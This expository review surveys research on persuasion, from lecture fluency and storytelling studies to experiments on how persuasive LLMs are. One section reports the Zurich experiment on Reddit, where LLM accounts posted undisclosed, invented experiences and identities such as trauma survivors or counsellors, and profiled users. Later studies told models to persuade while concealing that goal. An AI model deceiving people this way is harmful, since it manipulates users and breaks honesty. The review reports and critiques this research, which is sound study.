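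Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) reported a contrary result in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*. They set out to replicate the one-minute experiment, adding a second video so that students could correct their predictions after a first attempt. Across three experiments, the fluent lecturer generally raised students' predictions for both videos, but students also remembered more from the fluent lecturer. Miko Wilford had been an author of the 2013 paper, so the contrary result can't be attributed to a team hostile to the earlier work.

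In 2019 Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared polished lectures in Harvard physics courses with classes in which students worked on problems themselves, using the same material. Students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less. Because the experiment compared two methods of teaching, it provides little evidence about the effect of delivery alone. It does show that people can take the effort of learning as a sign that they aren't learning.

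### What could reconcile the results

Every fluency experiment that measured students' opinions of the lecturer found that they thought better of a polished one. Results differed on how much students believed they had learned and how much they actually learned.

Students' beliefs about how much they learned seem to depend on how prominent the lecturer is. In the 2013 and 2018 experiments, students could see the lecturer, and polished delivery raised their estimates. In the 2016 experiments, they saw slides and only heard her voice, and polished delivery mostly had no such effect. The diagrams and difficult concepts in those lectures gave students better evidence of whether they were keeping up. The studies also differed in other ways, so this interpretation is only a reasonable guess.

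The simplest explanation is that polished delivery has a small effect on actual learning, which appears in some experiments and not in others. Across the three 2016 experiments, the fluent lecturer's average advantage was about one point out of 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to 6, so experiments of this size can rule out a huge benefit but could still miss a useful one.

A dull delivery probably also reduces learning by giving students a reason to stop listening. But the students in the 2016 study knew that a test was coming and sat at a computer with headphones on, so even the hesitant lecturer may have kept most of their attention. They might have stopped listening in an ordinary lecture hall, or if they were watching a video they could close.

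### How ease can pass for truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in a message. A clear voice, a readable font, a simple sentence and a familiar idea all increase it. The person notices this ease as a vague feeling that things are going well. They can't tell from the feeling what caused it, so they have to guess, and may conclude that the message is true, that the speaker is good, or that they have learned the material.

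The guess is often sensible, because people do find it easier to take in what they already understand, but it goes wrong when something else made the message easy. Carpenter and colleagues review experiments in which students expected to remember more from text in a larger or more readable font, but did not. In another, students studied foreign words with either pictures or English translations. They found the pictures easier to study and expected to remember more, but the pictures didn't help their memory.

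Serra and Magreehan (2016), in *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor*, note that people may rate a presentation more highly when it is easy to take in, even if the content is the same. They found that fluency and ratings were positively correlated in a university course. This doesn't show that fluency raised the ratings, because teachers who speak smoothly may also have prepared better material.

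Repetition can make a statement seem true in a similar way. In a 1977 experiment, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students on three occasions, two weeks apart, to rate how likely various plausible statements were to be true. Students became more confident in the repeated statements, whether true or false, but not in the new ones. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign that it is true. A lecturer who keeps repeating a claim may therefore make it somewhat more believable without giving any further reason for it.

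Ease doesn't always help a speaker, though. Armstrong took the conclusions of four management papers, one of them his own, and rewrote them to be easier or harder to read without changing their content. Then 32 management faculty members rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7. For every paper, the easy version got the lowest rating, in one case 2.9 against 4.6 for the original. Presumably these readers took hard prose as a sign of serious research. But the hardest versions scored slightly below the originals. The study had few readers and only four passages, and Armstrong himself called the support modest.

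So the effort of following a speaker can count for or against them, depending on what the audience takes it to mean. Fox was pleasant to listen to, which may have helped the Lake Tahoe lecture, and listeners who couldn't follow it may have blamed the mathematics rather than Fox.

### The confidence heuristic

Listeners also treat a speaker's confidence as a sign that the speaker is right, a habit called the confidence heuristic. The speaker knows how good his or her evidence is, while the listener usually doesn't. If people mostly sound certain when their evidence is strong and hesitant when it is weak, a listener can learn something about the evidence from their tone. The heuristic stops working when a speaker sounds certain about everything, whether from temperament, training or an actor's skill.

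Confidence is different from fluency, since a person can stammer out "I am absolutely certain". The lecture experiments don't separate the two, because Carpenter's fluent lecturer also sounded confident. Research on witnesses isolates confidence better.

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested what happens when a confident person turns out to be wrong. In one of their experiments, as described in *The Psychologist*, people read the testimony of two witnesses to a car accident. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

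Both witnesses had made a mistake, so accuracy can't explain the reversal. The researchers attribute it to calibration, which is how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose two colleagues each give you a wrong train time. One says, "It's definitely 8:15," and the other says, "I think it's 8:15, but check." You now have reason to doubt the first colleague when they say "definitely". The second colleague warned you that they might be wrong, so it is still worth listening if they are certain about something tomorrow.

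In two related experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone accounted for which witness people believed. They argue that the confidence heuristic is a reasonable starting assumption, which people use when they have nothing else to go on and set aside once they have evidence of how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy.

### Why a lecture audience seldom makes the correction

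Participants in the witness experiments learned of a definite error, could connect it with a confident statement, and had another chance to judge the witness. Most lecture audiences have none of these advantages. Nobody tells them during the lecture that a claim was false. By the time a listener checks it at home, they have already submitted their feedback and have probably forgotten how certain the speaker sounded.

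Listeners need to know the subject to spot the error unaided, and they usually come to a lecture to learn it. Even those who know the subject may rate the speaker well, as the graduate students who had studied game theory did with Fox. A listener who is lost can also blame something other than the speaker's competence. One member of Fox's audiences noticed a gap but assumed that Fox had ideas to connect, complaining that he "misses the last few phrases", which would have tied them together.

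Asking questions should help listeners test a speaker's claims. Fox's audience had half an hour to do this, but each person could ask only one or two questions before he moved on, and he was good at evading them. A chatbot user is better placed because they can press the same point ten times or check it in another window, though that takes more effort than accepting the answer.

The researchers eventually told the Lake Tahoe audience that the expert was an actor and the lecture was gibberish, a blunter correction than any in the witness experiments. According to Schneider, some audience members still asked where they could read more about the subject.

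## How stories change beliefs: research on human storytelling, 2000–2020

The padding in the emptier Doctor Fox lectures included short stories unrelated to the lectures' topic, the biochemistry of memory. Lecturers more often tell a story to make a point. Psychologists have studied storytelling separately from the other charismatic tactics.

Green and Brock (2000) complained in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* that researchers had spent half a century on speeches and advertisements, while most people give far more attention to novels, films and soap operas. They proposed that stories persuade through narrative transportation, a state of absorption in which attention, mental images and feelings focus on the events of the story. A transported reader may not notice someone entering the room, and may lose sight of facts that contradict the story.

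Transportation fits neither route of the elaboration likelihood model very well. Transported readers stay inside the story, while people who weigh an argument keep turning away from it to consult their own opinions and knowledge. Transported readers also pay close attention, which people who rely on cues usually don't.

### Measuring absorption

Green and Brock measured transportation with 15 statements, such as "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended", which readers rate from 1 to 7. Four of the statements are about how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or scenes. Total scores run from 15 to 105.

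Their main story, "Murder at the Mall", came from a bestseller by Sherwin Nuland about how people die. In it, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death in a shopping centre. In one test of the scale, students who read it scored 74 on average. Those who read a version in which Katie instead gets the giggles while a clown blows bubbles averaged 62.

In the first experiment, 97 students read about the murder and then answered questions about the world. The half who were more absorbed in the story thought stabbings were more common and liked Katie more. They also tended to favour tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The story implied these beliefs without stating them. People who already feared crime might have found the story more gripping, so the researchers asked 50 other students for their opinions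 several weeks before they read it. Those opinions didn't predict how absorbed the students became.

Researchers have to control how absorbed readers are in a story to show that absorption changes beliefs, and this proved difficult. Green and Brock told some students to read like an actor preparing for a role, and others to look for words too hard for a fourth-grade reader. Neither instruction reliably changed the absorption scores. Several of the students looking for hard words said they had got caught up in the story and forgotten their task.

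The word-hunting worked in the fourth experiment, which used a milder story about a starving boy and his dog who are stranded on the ice and refuse to kill each other.

| What students did | Transportation score | Agreement with the story's values, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the story normally | 63.8 | 4.86 |
| Read it while looking for hard words | 59.0 | 4.65 |
| Read an unrelated story, or none | Not applicable | 4.50 |

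The first two groups read the same text, so a difference in content can't explain the difference in their beliefs. But the students who hunted for words remembered slightly less of the story, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in beliefs was no longer significant (p = 0.10). The comparison with the bottom row is less reliable because most of those students had come for an unrelated study. All the students answered in the same session, so none of the four experiments shows whether the changes lasted.

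### From absorption to belief

Green and Brock suggested several ways absorption could lead to belief. Absorbed readers may argue back less, because stopping to object would spoil the story. Vivid images may make the events feel like personal experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. Readers may also grow fond of the characters and adopt their views, much as they would adopt a likeable speaker's. Strong feelings about what happens to the characters could contribute to all of these effects.

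The researchers tested the first idea by asking students to go back through the murder story and circle any "false notes". The less absorbed half circled 10.5 passages on average, and the more absorbed half 4.1. That fits the theory, but it could also be that noticing false notes makes it hard to stay absorbed. There was less support for fondness for the characters, which could explain the link between absorption and belief on only one of the four measures of belief.

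*The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (Van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis, pooled 132 results from 76 articles. The more transported people were, the more they reported feelings that matched the story (a correlation of 0.57). Transportation also correlated with attitudes (0.44), intentions (0.31) and beliefs (0.26).

The correlation between absorption in a story and critical thoughts was only −0.20, so absorption accounts for about 4% of the variation in how much people argued back. This is weak support for the view, held by many researchers, that stories persuade mainly by absorbing people so that they argue back less. Absorption is much more strongly linked with feelings, but people usually report both on the same questionnaire, and somebody who enjoyed the story may rate everything highly.

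A more demanding test is whether transportation explains why a story persuades better than a plain message. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) used seven studies suitable for this test. Stories absorbed people more than plain messages, but this accounted for less than a tenth of the stories' persuasive advantage immediately afterwards, and for no detectable part of it later. Transportation may therefore explain rather little of why stories persuade, even though it describes well what happens to a reader who loves a story.

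### Stories against statistics

A story is clearly more persuasive than no story. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found that people exposed to a story shifted their beliefs (r = 0.17) and attitudes (r = 0.19) towards it, and their intentions by a similar amount. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, but only five studies measured it.

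A lecturer with ten minutes to fill also needs to know whether a story would persuade people more than ten minutes of evidence. At least six meta-analyses bear on this question, and they disagree. Allen and colleagues found statistics more persuasive across 15 investigations, while *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found a small advantage for stories. Xu (2022) pooled 50 studies with 13,113 participants and found practically no difference. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, instead measured the effect of films, television and radio dramas against no message or an unrelated one.

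The table puts the results on one scale, with positive numbers in favour of the story. Several are conversions from correlations.

| Meta-analysis | What the story was up against | Advantage of the story, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | A control condition | 0.39 (attitudes) |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message or an unrelated one | 0.24 |
| Oschatz and Marker | A message that wasn't a story | 0.14 |
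| *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* | A health message that wasn't a story | 0.13 |
| Xu | Statistics | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Allen and colleagues | Statistics | −0.20 |

If ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 30 points, an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations is about 4 points, and one of 0.03 is about 1 point. A story's advantage shrinks as the competing message gets better, and stories may have no advantage over good statistics.

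#### When each one wins

The findings disagree partly because researchers measured different outcomes. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2014), a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. Oschatz and Marker also found that stories were better at changing intentions and no better at changing beliefs, but they found that stories were better at changing attitudes too. A story about a woman whose screening caught a tumour might therefore get more listeners to book an appointment without changing their estimate of how often screening works.

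The audience's feelings also matter. In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) analysed 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for example because a threat was severe or the decision affected themselves, and less persuasive when the threat was mild or the decision affected others.

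This seems to conflict with the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that people with more at stake will weigh evidence more carefully. Four earlier studies by Freling (2014) and others suggest a way to reconcile the two, because they found that a personal stake made anecdotes less persuasive to people who felt safe but more persuasive to people who felt vulnerable. A healthy student choosing a health plan might therefore study the figures, while a frightened patient remembers what happened to a neighbour. The pattern isn't settled, though, since the 2020 analysis counts health among the emotional topics on which anecdotes are more persuasive, while Xu found no significant difference between stories and statistics in either health or other contexts.

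#### Whether the advantage lasts

Oschatz and Marker compared stories with other messages at follow-ups between one day and six months later. Stories had an advantage of 0.16 standard deviations, about the same as at the start. The effects of both kinds of message could still have faded at the same rate, which is how the researchers interpret the result. Rahmani and colleagues note that effects declined in almost every study that measured them both soon after a story and much later.

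### Stories exchanged on the doorstep

The most impressive evidence of lasting change comes from deep canvassing, in which a campaigner knocks on a door, asks about the voter's own experiences, listens without judging, and tells a personal story in return. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested this in South Florida and published the results in 2016. Their 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters for about ten minutes each, either about transgender people or, in the control group, about recycling. The conversations about transgender people reduced prejudice for at least three months.

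The canvassers' ten-minute doorstep conversations combined arguments, stories, attention and ordinary friendliness, so the first experiment couldn't show which of them mattered. In 2020 Kalla and Broockman reported three more experiments, with 6,869 voters. In one, some canvassers gave only arguments in favour of including unauthorised immigrants, which had no detectable effect. Others gave the same arguments but also non-judgmentally exchanged stories with voters. Those conversations reduced hostile attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. That is only 2 or 3 points on a typical scale from 0 to 100, but most attempts at persuasion on this subject fail.

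The researchers first attributed the effect to perspective-taking, in which voters recall a time when others judged them and see the parallel. In 2023 they published tests that examined the techniques separately. The results best supported a technique they called perspective-getting, or hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question. If that is right, hearing another person's story matters more than sharing one's own.

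Rahmani and colleagues similarly found that films and broadcasts reduced prejudice somewhat more than they changed other attitudes, though the difference was only weakly significant (p < 0.10).

### Reasons to doubt the averages

Journals may prefer studies in which stories worked, which would inflate every figure above. The usual checks for this bias are fairly reassuring. Neither Rahmani and colleagues nor Oschatz and Marker found that small studies tended to report larger effects. Van Laer and colleagues calculated that it would take between 80 and 6,627 unpublished null results, depending on the finding, to make their results non-significant. But that calculation assumes the missing studies average no effect, and some may have found that a story backfired.

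The setting makes a bigger difference. In Rahmani and colleagues' analysis, stories had an effect of 0.32 standard deviations in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, where the confidence interval includes zero. People in a laboratory have agreed to sit through the story, while people at home can turn to something else. Laboratory studies may therefore miss an advantage of stories. Participants tend to enjoy them more than equivalent lectures or leaflets, so a story may persuade more people in total because more of them stay to the end.

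Researchers also pick good stories. Green and Brock chose the murder story partly because it was highly involving, and another classic, "The Sniper", scored about as high. But a story from a popular mystery magazine scored 59, lower than the one about the clown. The average lecture anecdote would presumably score closer to the magazine story.

It is also hard to keep the content constant when comparing stories with other kinds of message. A murder rate and the story of one murder don't contain the same information, and adding the rate to the story changes the story. When a story persuades more people, it may be because it was more concrete, longer, or better written than the alternative. It is unclear, too, how much the medium matters. The health meta-analysis found significant effects for audio and video stories but not for printed ones, while in Oschatz and Marker's studies print did at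 least as well.

### What a witness adds

A lecturer who says "I stopped taking the tablets, and three weeks later I was in hospital" gives listeners evidence as well as a story, because if the claim is true, this has happened at least once. The lecturer can also answer questions about it, and has a reputation to lose if it turns out to be invented. A language model can write the same sentence, but the event it describes didn't happen. Generated stories may therefore persuade less than stories from real experience, at least when listeners know where they came from.

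That is only a hypothesis, and some evidence from research on human stories counts against it. Green and Brock told some readers that the murder story was a newspaper report and others that it was fiction, and the label made little difference to their absorption or beliefs. Van Laer and colleagues found that people were more absorbed in lifelike stories, but a story can be lifelike without being true. The podcast Opinion Science cites an experiment by Green and Donahue (2011) in which stories kept persuading people after being proven false. In South Florida, canvassers who weren't transgender also reduced prejudice against transgender people, so the speaker doesn't have to belong to the group.

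A novel is openly invented, so readers may forgive a novelist for things they wouldn't forgive in a witness. A human novelist may also know the world the novel describes. A program has a different advantage, because it can make each reader the main character. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people co-wrote stories about their own lives with AI. A fair test of whether a story persuades more when the speaker lived through it would use the same story, word for word, and tell listeners that it happened to the speaker, to somebody else, or to nobody.

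## Machines begin to argue: from Project Debater to GPT-4, 2019–2025

In February 2019 IBM put a computer program called Project Debater on stage in San Francisco to debate Harish Natarajan, a former finalist at the world debating championships, on whether governments should subsidise preschool. The program argued in favour, speaking in a female voice from a black screen about five and a half feet tall. About 800 people watched, and Fortune (2019) reported flashes of humour in the program's speeches.

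According to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*, Project Debater had 15 minutes to search millions of stored newspaper articles and Wikipedia entries for sentences relevant to the motion, without internet access. Natarajan spent the same 15 minutes making notes. They then took turns giving four-minute speeches, followed by two-minute closing statements.

Before the debate, 79% of the audience agreed with the program's side and 13% with Natarajan's. Afterwards the figures were 62% and 30%, and Natarajan won because his side had gained support. But 58% said the program had done more to enrich their knowledge, while 20% said he had. Nobody tested what they had learned, but it looks as if many of them found Natarajan more convincing even though they thought the program was more informative.

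The vote probably exaggerates the gap. The program started with most of the audience on its side and could gain at most 21 points, while Natarajan had far more people to win over. Still, Government Technology reported that Noam Slonim, who led the project, conceded on stage that the program's rhetorical skills were not at Natarajan's level. In a later evaluation, 15 people judged speeches by the program and three expert debaters on nearly 80 topics. The program's opening statements scored well, but on average it scored slightly below the humans. Its weakness was in answering what the opponent had just said.

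By 2026 general-purpose language models were changing more minds in text conversations than elite debaters did. That reverses the 2019 result for typed argument, but it is little evidence of who would be more persuasive in front of a live audience.

### Written messages, 2021–2024

Large language models (LLMs) made a purpose-built debating machine unnecessary. Anyone could ask one for 200 words in favour of a smoking ban, and researchers could test the result against a person's text of the same length. Most of the studies from 2021 to 2024 that Rogiers and colleagues surveyed found LLMs about as persuasive as human writers. Hui Bai and colleagues found this for messages on policies such as smoking and gun control. Elise Karinshak and colleagues found that people rated GPT-3's pro-vaccination messages above those of public health authorities, but the ratings measured only how effective the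 messages seemed.

In many of these studies, the models had easy opponents, non-experts recruited online. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, instead collected messages from eight professional political consultants. In late 2023 they randomly assigned 4,955 Americans to read messages by GPT-4, messages by the consultants, or none. The topics were vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged.

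GPT-4's messages moved readers about 3.0 points further than the consultants' when arguing for a position, and about 2.4 points further when arguing against one. But the lead came from positions associated with the political right, and all the consultants were Democrats. GPT-4 only equalled the consultants when they argued for what they probably believed. Consultants also tend to work in teams for weeks, so a short message written alone may not show them at their best.

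The same experiment tested whether GPT-4 was more persuasive when it wrote like a member of the reader's own party. The researchers told it to write some messages in the language of a committed Democrat or Republican, without naming the party. Matching the reader's party made little difference on average, even though people usually find it easier to agree with someone like themselves. Matched messages did 1.2 points better than plain ones when they argued for a position and 1.3 points worse when they argued against one, and neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 may have imitated partisans poorly, since readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time.

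Readers also couldn't reliably tell when an AI had written the messages. About 22% of those who read GPT-4's messages thought an AI had written them, compared with 25% of those who read only the consultants' messages.

Fitting messages to the individual gave mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found across studies with 1,788 people that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. But Rogiers and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 did no better with messages tailored to up to nine personal attributes than with one good generic message.

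In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on the social network X that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. His forecast went beyond the evidence, since the experiments published by then mostly showed models persuading about as well as amateurs. He also didn't say which people the AI would have to outperform, or by what means. Later results in text support his prediction of superhuman persuasion, but whether it comes well before superhuman general intelligence depends on how general intelligence is defined.

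These early studies mostly tested single messages. Researchers then turned to conversation.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists had long thought that evidence does little to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, because the belief meets a psychological need. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, proposed a simpler reason, that the evidence had been too weak or too general. As MIT Sloan explains, two people can believe the same theory on different grounds, and a debunker who hasn't heard a particular argument won't be ready to rebut it.

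The researchers recruited more than 2,000 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory in their own words and gave the evidence that had convinced them. A model summarized this in one sentence, and the participant rated how far they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that person's reasons in a written conversation, after which the participant rated their belief in the sentence again. A control group talked with the model about something else.

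The conversations reduced belief by about 20% in relative terms, so someone who started at 80 out of 100 would typically end at about 64. The effect was still there after ten days and after two months. In an archive that corrects the study's data, Costello and colleagues give the same figure and add that belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell. Even people with deeply entrenched beliefs changed their minds to some extent.

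The two-month follow-up was far longer than Chaiken's in 1980. The elaboration likelihood model predicts lasting change when people weigh arguments, so the result favours the view that the evidence changed people's minds, though it doesn't prove it. The chatbot also had an advantage that few lecturers on contested subjects have, because the beliefs it argued against were mostly false and there was plenty of evidence against them.

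Later experiments count against another possible explanation, that believers trusted the chatbot because they saw a machine as neutral. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked even when participants thought the AI was a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a 2026 experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, compared the labels "AI" and "human" directly and concluded that chatbots succeed despite the AI label. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, tested eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4 and found that the effect survived most of the changes.

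### GPT-4 in a timed debate

Costello and colleagues didn't test human persuaders, so they couldn't say whether a well-informed person would have done as well. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, gave people and the model the same task. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they ran 600 typed debates with 900 Americans on 30 topics, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms.

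Participants first rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. The researchers then assigned each participant a random side and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. Each side had four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants then rated the proposition again. Some opponents, human and AI, also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

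| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent, compared with an ordinary human | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without them | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal details | −16% | −42% to +23% |

Only the first of these differences is statistically significant. The researchers also expressed this result as a probability. Odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that GPT-4 with personal details was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812), leaving out ties. The confidence interval converts to roughly 56% to 72%. On the 5-point scale, the advantage over an ordinary human was about a third of a point.

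Much of the press took the study as proof that tailoring works, and the original paper encouraged this by reporting that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal details than without them. That result came from a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) gives the correct result, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Tailoring may still help, but the study does not establish that it does.

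In the transcripts, GPT-4 relied heavily on logic and facts, and its prose was harder to read. The humans told more stories, appealed more to what they had in common with their opponents, and expressed more support and trust. They used more of a warm lecturer's methods, but did only as well as GPT-4 or worse.

This wasn't a fair test of storytelling, though. The humans were strangers typing under time limits, often for a side they hadn't chosen, and probably few of them were gifted storytellers. The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first, which limited how warm it could be. The format also made persuasion harder. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, participants on average moved towards the side they had just defended.

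About three-quarters of GPT-4's opponents realised they were debating an AI. Participants who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position than those who thought they were debating a person. Perhaps they found it easier to concede a point to a machine, or good arguments made them suspect they were facing one. Adjusting for these beliefs barely changed the main result.

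### Claude against persuaders paid to win

Salvi and colleagues paid their debaters the same whether or not they persuaded anyone. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave human persuaders a financial incentive to persuade. The study is often cited under the name of Philipp Schoenegger, the first author of an earlier version.

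The researchers gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid them for correct ones. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts of events. During the quiz, 180 people worked alone, and the rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that the advice might not help.

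| Answer the persuader argued for | Quiz takers who chose it, with Claude | Quiz takers who chose it, with a paid human |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

People working alone got 70% of the answers right. Accuracy fell to 55% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62% when a human did. People lost money because of what a persuader told them, which an attitude scale can't show. Still, people can change a trivia answer without hurting their pride, and the human persuaders were ordinary people with an incentive rather than skilled speakers.

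#### Whether conviction explains the lead

Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude won partly by sounding sure. They counted three kinds of words in the chats: hedges, such as "maybe", which express doubt; boosters, such as "deeply", which strengthen a statement; and maximisers, such as "absolutely", which express the highest degree. Claude used more maximisers than the humans did, and persuaders who used more of them won more often. The researchers connect this to the confidence heuristic, people's tendency to believe speakers who sound confident.

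They then estimated how much each feature of the text contributed to Claude's lead of about 8 points. Maximisers accounted for about 1.4 points, the only statistically significant contribution. The estimate for length was larger, at 4.8 points, but so imprecise that the true figure could be zero. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14, so it had much more room for reasons. Claude also hedged less, but hedging made no detectable difference to the quiz takers.

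Results from DeepSeek v3 weaken the simple explanation that conviction persuades. It used maximisers even more often than Claude, yet was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall (62.6% against 59.3% on the questions both groups had answered). It was more persuasive than they were when arguing for wrong answers. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek's quiz takers were in a separate experiment. All of these word counts were exploratory, and researchers later tested markers of conviction again with more skilled human opponents.

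Claude's lead also shrank by roughly a point per question, from about 13 points on the first. The decline was concentrated in questions where it argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they later followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Those who had the same experience with a human followed the human's advice about as often as before.

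This resembles the witness experiments, in which people stopped trusting a confident speaker after an error. It is less clear that the quiz takers were reacting against Claude's confidence, since they may have tired of its repetitive phrasing. But Claude lost most of its lead within ten short questions, which is a bad sign for any chatbot meant to keep an audience for a term.

### Invented witnesses on Reddit

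Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested LLMs on people who, unlike the participants in all these experiments, didn't know they were in a study. They ran the test on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. Another model compared them in a tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay. For some replies, models first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

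The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Users objected that they had never consented, that the accounts broke the forum's rule against undisclosed bots, and that strangers had profiled them. They were particularly angry about accounts that had posed as professionals or as people with a history of trauma. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the draft paper was taken offline, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

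Some users also objected on scientific grounds, asking how the researchers knew that the accounts replying to their bots weren't bots themselves. Jaidka and Ahmed add that consent rules protect individuals, but an experiment like this can also harm a community that depends on people being who they say they are.

Reddit let the moderators release the AI comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts.

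| What the comment contained | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreement or correction | 93.3% |
| Reference to outside sources, such as research or laws | 74.8% |
| Claim of first-hand experience | 64.7% |
| Adopted identity, such as a profession or a survivor | 42.9% |
| Claim of formal credentials | 3.9% |

The models invented all of these identities and experiences, including the work as a counsellor. In one comment, a model wrote "I work in tech" and went on to describe construction workers it had supposedly met. The models seldom claimed a degree and more often claimed first-hand experience. They had apparently learned, perhaps from human writers, that such testimony is useful in an argument.

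In earlier studies of the same forum, most human counterarguments made no claim to authority, and the rest relied mainly on experience. The AI accounts used both experience and outside sources far more often. But nobody has compared the AI comments with human comments from the same threads, so some of the difference could come from the topics or from how each study counted claims to authority.

The labels have weaknesses too. Another language model, Llama 3.3, assigned them. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors, but for claims of experience they relied on tests of the labelling scheme from other work. The archive also doesn't record which model wrote a comment or whether it used a profile of the reader.

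Most importantly, the analysis covers what the accounts wrote, not how it affected readers. Each account reportedly earned between 6 and 12 deltas, so the comments sometimes worked, but this doesn't show that the invented experiences were the reason. A comment with a false biography might have earned its delta for a law it also cited.

### Manner or evidence

By mid-2025 there were two plausible explanations of why LLMs persuade people. One was their manner, since they sound certain, write fluently and can adopt whatever identity suits the argument. The other was the content of their arguments, since they can draw on extensive information to produce evidence that addresses the objection a particular person has just raised.

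The conspiracy study suggested that content persuaded people, and so did the debates, in which GPT-4 argued from logic and facts. The quiz gave some evidence that manner did. The Reddit comments contained plenty of both. None of these four studies could settle the question, because they compared an AI with a human or with no persuader, and an AI differs from a human in many ways at once. Claude used more maximisers than its rivals, but it also wrote five times as much and used harder words, and someone with more to say may well sound surer.

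Statistical adjustment helps only a little with this. Liu and colleagues could count words, but they hadn't told Claude to sound certain in some chats and doubtful in others, so the effect of its conviction was mixed with the effects of other differences between chats. Salvi and colleagues did randomize whether GPT-4 received personal details. Those details don't seem to have changed its style. The researchers suspect they changed which arguments it chose, but the difference in persuasion was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

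An assumed identity is even harder to classify, because a witness's story also looks like evidence. If an account writes "I'm a nurse, and I've watched three patients refuse this vaccine and die", removing the nurse's story also removes the report of three deaths. To make progress, researchers had to give a single model different instructions.

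## Storytelling tested against facts in chatbots, 2023–2026

Hackenburg and colleagues did this with 19 models and 707 political issues. Their three experiments had 76,977 participants but 42,357 different people, because many took part more than once. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an issue to discuss, a model to talk to, and one of eight sets of instructions for the model. One issue was whether police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public places.

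Every model was instructed to persuade the user of a given position without revealing this goal. The eight sets of instructions then specified how to do it. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and about nine minutes. Most of the control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as dogs or iPhones.

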